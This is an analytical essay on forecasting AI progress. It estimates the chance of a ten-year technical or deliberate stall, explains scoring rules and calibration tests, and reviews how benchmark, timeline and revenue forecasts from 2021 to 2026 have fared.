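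Some technologies have stalled for much longer. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as the result of three or four generations of engine, each of which levelled off before a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976, and that record has stood for fifty years. Engineers still had ideas for faster aircraft, but nobody wanted them enough to pay for them or change the rules. This is probably the most realistic model for a very long technical stall in AI. It would require people to stop wanting more capable AI, and demand currently looks like the least likely thing to fail.

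### Halting AI on purpose

Governments or companies could also stop progress while the methods still work. Developers took small steps in that direction in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The halt kept that model from the public, but OpenAI's perplexity scores include a later model, GPT-6.2, that predicts text far better than GPT-5.2.

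Anthropic has delayed training as well as release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he expected that progress would "still seem fast". Anthropic has since put off pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a second Amodei essay published on 30 November and quoted in Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend. He will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

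Outsiders can't check Anthropic's schedule because, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. But the author also found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October. He believes the delay was real because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

A six-week delay is too short to show up as a stall. At 14 points a year, the Epoch index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, less than the uncertainty in a single score. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* also reports that smaller research projects are continuing.

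One company also can't hold back the frontier for long. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped, a competitor would soon have the best system. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would probably take the lead within about a year. A deliberate ten-year stall therefore requires an agreement that includes China.

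Most of the proposals under discussion would slow AI without stopping it. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help develop its successor, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, and the wait added a full 75 days to each cycle, its pace would fall to about 71% of what it would have been. The real effect should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he isn't proposing a ten-year halt.

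The limits Pachocki proposes could last longer. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. These limits would have no end date, so if the safety research took ten years, they would stay in place for ten years. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that perplexity per token isn't comparable between companies, since Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces. A cap on perplexity alone also may not cause a stall, because OpenAI's models became much more capable from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 even though their perplexity scores barely moved.

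The AI Futures Project goes furthest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

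Alexander gives a 40% chance to a well-designed pause agreed by the United States and China. If a quarter of such agreements stopped gains in ability completely, and one in ten of those lasted ten years (both figures are invented), negotiated pauses would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a ten-year stall. That is more than the 0.6% from the middle column. Politics could therefore account for most of the probability of such a long stall, even though most arguments about stalls concern technology.

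Forecasters should say whether their probability covers a technical stall, a deliberate one, or both, because the same evidence can make one more likely and the other less likely. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes a technical stall less likely, but it also strengthens the case for a deliberate one. Faster progress was the first reason Amodei gave in September for slowing down. After reading METR's report, a forecaster could revise both probabilities and still keep the same overall number.

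A forecast that assumes "no pause" still needs to define what counts as a pause. Anthropic's six-week delay might already count under a strict definition, although it is clearly not the "major pause" that 80,000 Hours excludes. A condition such as "no agreement that stops the largest training runs for more than six months" would be less ambiguous.

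## How such probabilities can be checked

No single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 100%. If AI progress stalls for ten years, a person who gave that a 6% chance can fairly answer that unlikely things sometimes happen. To judge forecasters, one has to score many of their forecasts and compare the averages. Doing this for ten-year stalls could take centuries, so researchers also use faster checks, though none fully replaces waiting.

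### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 80% scores 1.61 and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.36.

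The two scores differ most when a near-certain forecast fails. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a person who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend the logarithmic score for rare catastrophes because it strongly discourages forecasters from dismissing them.

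The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has probability p but reports q. Their expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. The expected logarithmic score is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected penalty is lowest.

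Penalizing a forecast by its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if a stall happens and 0 if it doesn't, wouldn't encourage people to report what they believe. A person who believes a stall has a 10% chance and reports q would expect a penalty of 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q, or 0.1 + 0.8q, which is lowest when q is zero. Anyone else who thought a stall less likely than not would also do best by reporting zero.

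A proper scoring rule gives the right incentive only to people who care about their average score. Someone who wants to look far-sighted has a reason to exaggerate. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) shows this with ten questions to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90%. A rival says 99% to all of them, and nine of the ten events happen. The rival was closer than the crowd on those nine and could claim to have seen them coming. But the rival's average Brier score is worse, at 0.098 against 0.090 for the crowd, because the one miss outweighs the nine small gains. So a bold forecaster's three or four correct predictions in a row about AI are weaker evidence of skill than they seem.

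### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little. In an invented example, 20 of 100 events happen. Nora gives every event 20%. Omar gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Nora's Brier score is 0.16 and Omar's is 0.07. The difference comes entirely from Omar's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is called discrimination.

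The average Brier score equals the calibration error plus b(1 − b) minus a discrimination term, where b is the share of events that happen. The b(1 − b) term, which is 0.16 here, measures how hard the questions are for someone who knows only the base rate. The discrimination term is 0 for Nora and 0.09 for Omar.

A person could give every fast-moving technology a 2% chance of stalling for ten years and turn out to be well calibrated. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether AI is more or less likely to stall than the others.

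### How much one decade can show

Suppose A gives a ten-year stall a 10% chance and B gives it 40%.

| Outcome | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Probability A gave this outcome | Probability B gave this outcome | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stall | 0.01 | 0.16 | 90% | 60% | A, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Stall | 0.81 | 0.36 | 10% | 40% | B, by 4 to 1 |

A reader who starts with equal trust in A and B should be only 60% confident in A's figure after a decade without a stall. It would take eight such decades in a row, each independent of the others, to favour A by more than 20 to 1. A stall would be stronger evidence, raising the reader's confidence in B's figure to 80%, but both A and B consider a stall less likely than no stall.

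The problem is much worse for smaller probabilities. The previous section's middle and high estimates for a ten-year stall were 0.6% and 6%. A decade without a stall favours the lower figure by only 0.994/0.94, or about 1.06 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take more than 500 years without a stall.

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5% for the next ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists got lower, and therefore better, scores (0.01 against 0.06 across the 10- and 25-year forecasts). If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. One event would have reversed the ranking, so the ranking is weak evidence of which group judged the danger better.

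The timing of rulings also distorts forecasters' scores. A judge can rule out a ten-year stall as soon as AI clearly improves, but can't confirm one until the ten years are over. If forecasters answered a new stall question every year from 2027, every ruling before 2037 would be a "no", whatever the true probability. Until then, scoring only the settled questions would favor the forecasters who gave stalls the lowest chances.

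### Thirty questions that count as two

Hundreds of questions about AI are answered within a year or so, but they only partly solve the problem of slow evidence, because many of them depend on the same few causes. If a company finds a better way to train models, scores may rise on thirty benchmarks at once, and a forecaster who expected fast progress will do well on all thirty. It would be a mistake to count these as thirty separate successes, since they all result from the same improvement.

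If a forecaster's errors on any two questions have the same correlation r, then n questions give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 30/15.5, or about two.

| Number of questions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

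Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of questions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand questions would still count as only about two independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for AI questions, and it surely differs between sets. It is probably high among benchmark scores from the same year and lower between, say, a benchmark score, the price of memory chips and a vote in the US Congress. Spreading the questions over several causes and several years therefore makes for a better test of forecasters. Twenty questions spread over five years can be a better test than 200 from the same spring.

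### Questions with earlier answers

A forecaster who expects a stall must also expect something to go wrong first. Other people could ask about that, for example whether the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be above 180 at the end of 2027, or whether the largest cloud companies will cut their investment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar set of LEAP questions, in which the institute asked about the steps that would lead to an intelligence explosion in order to test the idea.

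Such questions directly test the part of a stall forecast about whether clear gains are about to stop, and partly test the part about whether something new could restore them. They provide almost no test of whether a halt that has already lasted two years would last another eight, because someone could predict next year's benchmark scores perfectly without knowing how long investors would stay away after a crash. That condition had the largest effect on the final probability.

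Conditional forecasts can at least show where people disagree. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. This meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Since models with different algorithms are hard to compare, participants had to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' economic value. They then answered again, assuming that AI had achieved various results on tests of research ability.

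| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap fell from 12 points to 2.5, which suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would get that good at research, something people can observe, and much less about what would follow. Good results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected AI to do well on it by 2027. That is useful to know before paying to run the test.

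The groups stayed far apart on the effects on society. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained, so they would probably still disagree if the acceleration happened.

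METR calls the results only suggestive. With 8 or 10 people in a group, one person changing their answer can move the median. Some participants also seem to have understood the questions differently. More generally, nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true.

The same method would work well for a stall. Someone could ask A and B how likely a two-year halt would be to last ten years. If both say 50%, then A's 10% chance of a ten-year stall implies a 20% chance of a two-year halt, and B's 40% implies 80%. They then differ only about whether a halt will begin, and the next few years should bring them closer together. If A says 20% and B says 80%, both must give a two-year halt a 50% chance, and they differ only about how long it would last, which even a two-year halt wouldn't settle.

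### Bets and coherence tests

A and B could also bet. If B pays A $25 for a ticket that pays $100 after a ten-year stall, each expects to gain $15. Offering such a bet is good evidence that both mean what they say. They also have to agree in advance on what counts as a stall, which is often the most useful part. But B's $25 would be tied up for ten years, and at 5% annual interest it could grow to about $41 elsewhere, slightly more than the $40 he expects from the ticket. B should therefore refuse the bet unless the stakes earn interest while they wait, even though he thinks the price is in his favour.

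Even a well-designed bet depends on one outcome, so it doesn't show who is right. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought bet their reputations instead. Both sides would help write the questions, and each would say beforehand how much it would change its mind after each possible result. This makes it harder for the losing side to explain the result away.

A questioner can check a forecaster's answers for contradictions without knowing the outcome, because the rules of probability link them. In the METR pilot, for instance, a person who gave a probability of 8% overall and 18% if the condition about month-long projects held couldn't consistently give that condition a probability above 8/18, or about 44%.

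Tetlock and colleagues tested whether forecasters' probabilities were coherent for risks that accumulate over time. A constant 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, for example, implies a 63.4% chance over a century (1 − 0.99^100). Adding the yearly chances gives 100% and averaging them gives 1%, both of which are wrong. The forecasters' answers for 10 and 25 years were closer to the correct formula than to simple addition, but most of those who had given at least 10% for the first five years raised their figures too little for the longer periods.

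A stall forecast should pass the same coherence test. Someone who gives 2% to a ten-year stall beginning by 2028, and also 2% to one beginning by 2036, is giving almost no chance to a stall beginning in the eight years between. They may have a reason, but more likely they just meant "very unlikely" both times. The test can detect this kind of error, but it can't detect forecasts that are consistent with each other and all higher than they should be.

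### Whether revisions are predictable

How a forecast changes over time is also evidence about its quality. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If they expect their probability to be higher next month, on average, they should raise it now.

Lewis argues that the rule fixes only the average, though people often take it to mean that good forecasts must go up and down at random. Lewis is responding to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complains of watching others update slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions". Suppose someone gives a president a 60% chance of re-election. Good news would raise this to 63%, and bad news would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, even though the forecaster expects to revise upwards two times out of three.

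Forecasts on questions with a deadline often drift in one direction for a long time. A reader commenting on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of forecasting whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. The correct probability starts at 65% and falls every day that no zero appears. Similarly, the chance that a stall begins by the end of 2028 should usually shrink a little with each clearly better model and jump if better models stop appearing. A steady decline in that forecast wouldn't show that forecasters were slow to update.

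Checking whether forecasters update too slowly requires many questions. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* covers about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On average, a rise in the forecast one day was followed by a slight fall the next, probably because forecasts on questions with few participants are noisy. On the questions with the most participants, forecasts tended slightly to keep moving in the same direction the next day, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, but this effect was gone over two days. This suggests that forecasters aren't very slow to respond to daily news, but they could still be slow to update over several years.

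Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) provides a test for whether people revise their probabilities too much or too little. It measures movement by adding up the squares of the changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, total movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt's probability for fully automated AI research by about the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%. His movement was 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022, while his uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. If dozens of his forecasts behaved like this, he would be overreacting to news. One forecast can't show that, because the rule holds only on average.

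### Metaculus' dates for AGI

Metaculus' forecasts for AGI suit these tests because hundreds of people have revised them for years. In 2020, the median date in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By February 2025, Metaculus users had brought it forward to 2030. An easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), concerns one system that can pass several tests, including the mathematics part of a US college admissions exam. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median for this question had moved from 2050 to January 2026, with most of the change occurring within about a year.

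The table shows both medians from then on. Its last figure comes from a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved. The third column gives a rough probability of general AI by the end of 2030, estimated by drawing straight lines between the published quartiles.

| Date of forecast | General AI, median | General AI by the end of 2030 | Weakly general AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | | December 2026 |
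| February 2025 | April 2030 | 52% | |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 42% | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 37% | October 2027 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | | |

The median forecast for the arrival of the weakly general system was two years away in December 2024 and still two years away ten months later. A rational forecaster could produce the same pattern. If the chance of arrival is a constant 29% a year, the median stays about two years away until the system arrives.

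The median date for general AI moved by more than three years in eight months. The averaging rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, so the third column is the better test. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, eight months without it would have lowered the probability from 52% to about 48%. The remaining 11 points must come from forecasters changing their minds or from new ones joining, as the total rose from 1,499 to about 1,800.

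None of this shows that the crowd was irrational. Metaculus's date got earlier over the five years before 2025 and then later during 2025, so anyone who had concluded that the crowd was slow and that its date would keep getting earlier would have been wrong that year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* finds the same reversal among prominent individual forecasters, who moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Because they were reacting to the same news, their many revisions amount to only a few independent ones. A revision test would need dozens of AI questions with different causes to show whether forecasters react too slowly.

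### What is known about long-range forecasts

There is little research on whether anyone can forecast accurately ten or more years ahead. Past predictions are hard to score because few were precise enough. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1977 forecast that the average fuel efficiency of US cars would be 27 to 29 miles per gallon. To score it, a judge would have to know whether it meant new cars or every car on the road. AI forecasts have the same problem, and it may be worse for them because METR's tasks and Epoch AI's benchmarks may not exist in their present form in 2036.

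Tetlock and colleagues could score 25-year forecasts because they had asked precise questions in 1988 and 1997. In both years they asked how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked whether various borders would change.

| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
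| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists also forecast proliferation more accurately than a formula based on how often such changes turned out to happen, but their expertise gave them no advantage on borders. Accuracy fell on both topics as forecasts extended further into the future, and the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead.

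This is probably the best evidence that forecasts over such periods can contain real information, but it is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had about a minute for each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought a risk was 3% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.01%. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, which they say made the questions easier. The leading AI systems have changed much faster than national borders, so I would be surprised if skill carried over fully to AI.

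### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable to use

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore probabilities of human extinction from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, considers three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate needs a set of similar past cases, as car insurers have, but AI has never caused an extinction. A deductive estimate needs a reliable theory, like the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts, and nobody has one for AI. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, an AI expert at the high end of the group gave extinction by 2100 a 12% chance, while a superforecaster at the low end gave it almost no chance, a difference of at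 least a factor of 100.

A good track record on other questions wouldn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Identifying the better forecaster from their scores with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. So a person could exaggerate every tiny risk a thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

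Parts of this argument apply less to a stall than to extinction. A stall has precedents, such as the AI winters and the airspeed record, although people can reasonably disagree about which ones are relevant. The growth of effective compute also provides a partial theory, because it gives a rough idea of how far spending would have to fall to cause a stall. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on today's AI reveal little about the future AI that people fear. This is hardly a problem for forecasting a stall in the next two years, because today's data measure the same abilities that would have to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of clear AI milestones are more achievable.

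The objection is much stronger against the claim that a stall would last ten years. The low and high estimates in the previous section, 0.03% and 6%, differ by a factor of 200, and hardly anyone has evidence about how long a halt would last. Nobody's forecasting record could show whether 0.6% is a better estimate than 0.06%. The evidence can support calling a ten-year technical stall unlikely, but not assigning it a precise probability.

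### Acting on uncertain numbers

People who refuse to give a probability still have to make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $100 million. The centre will be worth $130 million if AI keeps improving and $40 million if progress stalls. If p is the probability of a stall, the centre's expected value in millions of dollars is 130 − 90p, which is more than 100 only if p is below one-third. A company that builds is therefore acting as if p is below one-third, even if nobody there has stated a figure.

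The same calculation shows how precise the number needs to be. A, at 10%, would build, and B, at 40%, would not, but people at 0.6% and 6% would make the same choice. A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI, recommends starting from the thresholds at which a decision changes, since people in policy care about these probabilities only in relation to particular decisions. This is good advice, and it makes many arguments about exact percentages unnecessary.

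Aryeh Englander makes a similar reply in a comment on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, whose newsletter was then called AI Snake Oil. If the estimates are so unreliable, he asks, how can the two be confident that restricting AI would make things worse? They would answer that a government has to justify costly rules to citizens who disagree, and can't do so with a guess. They don't object to companies using forecasts privately, but they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That seems right where such policies exist. But where the merits of every option depend on how fast AI will improve, the decision will rest on somebody's probability, and it is better to state that probability publicly.

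Forecasters can also give a range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 17%. The three unseen sides could also have stars, making four in total, so the Plausibility is 67%. Someone asked for a single probability might say 33%, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that figure wouldn't show how much they don't know about the die, which the gap between 17% and 67% measures.

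Two people who both give a stall 10% could differ in how much evidence they have. One may have strong evidence, with 10% of it for a stall and 90% against. The other may have almost none, with 1% for, 9% against and 90% unknown. The Plausibility of a stall, which is the share for it plus the unknown share, is 10% for the first person and 91% for the second. The second person should expect to change their mind a lot as evidence comes in.

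Ranges are hard to score. Someone who always answers "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong, but their answers are useless. A range that includes one-third also doesn't settle whether the company should build. Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by publishing a single number that others can score, along with a range that shows how easily that number might move.

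## How forecasts of AI progress have fared so far

Since 2021, most people who forecast AI's test scores have predicted scores that were too low, often by a wide margin. They have done better at forecasting AI's effects on the wider economy. AI company leaders have instead tended to predict milestones too early.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Three were about the best scores AI would reach in 2024 on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI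 would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Any one of these could be bad luck, since events with a 7% chance do happen. If the four results were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', which favours the experts by 65 to 1. But better language models drove all four. If that one cause decided all the results, only each group's lowest figure matters, and the results favour the experts by about 4 to 1.

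The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the real amount. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate.

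### Forecasts one year ahead

The tournament's participants already had a warning that scores on MATH could rise faster than forecast. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score a year later would be 12.7%, and it turned out to be 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) attributes the jump to a single model, Minerva, which raised the record from 7%. Superforecasters in the tournament's first round did not anticipate the jump. They gave only a 5% chance that the score would pass 55% by 2024, but it reached 69.6% by June 2023.

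After the first miss, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. Both results fell near the middle of what he expected, with MATH at the 41st percentile of his distribution and MMLU at the 66th. He had listed several possible improvements and assumed that only some would arrive, but most did. He had also forgotten that larger models would train on more data. Two questions are too few to show skill, but his record suggests that forecasters can correct a large error within a year once they look at where the gains come from.

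In a larger test, the AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
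| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores were good, and one of the errors was an overestimate. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the combined total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. But revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19 billion.

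The respondents expected unusually fast AI progress, with half of them predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI found that this half's forecasts for 2025 were no more accurate than the rest, and if anything slightly less accurate. A person can be right about next year's benchmarks and still be badly wrong about 2035, or the reverse.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

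The LEAP panel, which began forecasting in 2025, had more recent data than the tournament's participants but made a similar mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares results up to October 2026 with forecasts by the panel and by Todd, who joined it in August 2025. The forecasts in the table are for the end of 2026.

| Measure | Panel | Todd | Result so far |
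|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly below Todd's figure | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% (median expert) | 23% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading developers | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts are the most surprising. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted that AI would score 40% at the end of 2025. Todd answered some months later and was forecasting for a date one year later, but he predicted 32%, which was still more optimistic than most of the panel. He had expected AI to reach 97% in 2030.

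The result for LiveCodeBench Pro is less solid. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the panel's forecasts between November and December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. But a reader pointed out that the 33% came from a set of only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which were new. If we count every problem that at least one model had solved, the frontier moved from 20% to 33%, a much smaller jump than from 7% to 33%. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but by less than a comparison of single-model scores suggests.

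One of Todd's two explanations for his own misses is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend. He therefore often forecast something halfway between the two. To illustrate the effect, over 21 months a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 8-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 38-fold. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 17-fold, less than half the growth under the faster trend. His hedge was reasonable, because a trend that is only a year old may well be a blip.

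He also misread benchmark scores. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it reflects about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose each round of progress doubles the odds of a correct answer. A model that starts at 2% then scores about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who expected two more points each time would have predicted 14% at the end. Extending recent gains this way makes forecasts too low when scores are low, and too high near the top, where each doubling of the odds adds fewer points.

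For three of the five formal forecasts he reviews, the outcome fell within his stated range. The other two forecasts were much too low. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. But he is judging his own forecasts, and his revenue forecast may still prove too high.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

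The researchers' median of 2054 still leaves some chance of a solution by 2026. If they gave it the same chance every year, a 50% chance over 30 years works out at 2.3% a year, or about 4.5% by the end of 2026. The tournament's participants gave the Olympiad gold roughly the same chance. Todd did no better, with a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

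Mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd says doing so could take several years. Other results are easier to check. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If the Navier–Stokes proof fails, the researchers will look less wrong about Millennium problems, but they would still have expected AI to take many years longer to solve open problems than it did.

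### Dates from people who build AI

Company leaders have mostly been too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18 months to arrive. Some of their bold forecasts came true. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

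Other claims had clear deadlines and missed them. Elon Musk said AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false, though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to assess. The programmer Victor Taelin was also wrong when he said he would bet up to 100k on AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, AI solved one about nine months after that deadline.

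McLau's forecast of mathematical progress was more informative than the median researcher's, because he was wrong by months and the median researcher was probably wrong by decades. His forecast still counts as a failure, because a yes-or-no question is scored only on whether the event happens by the deadline. Anyone who bet on forecasts of this kind would have lost most of the bets, despite having the right general picture.

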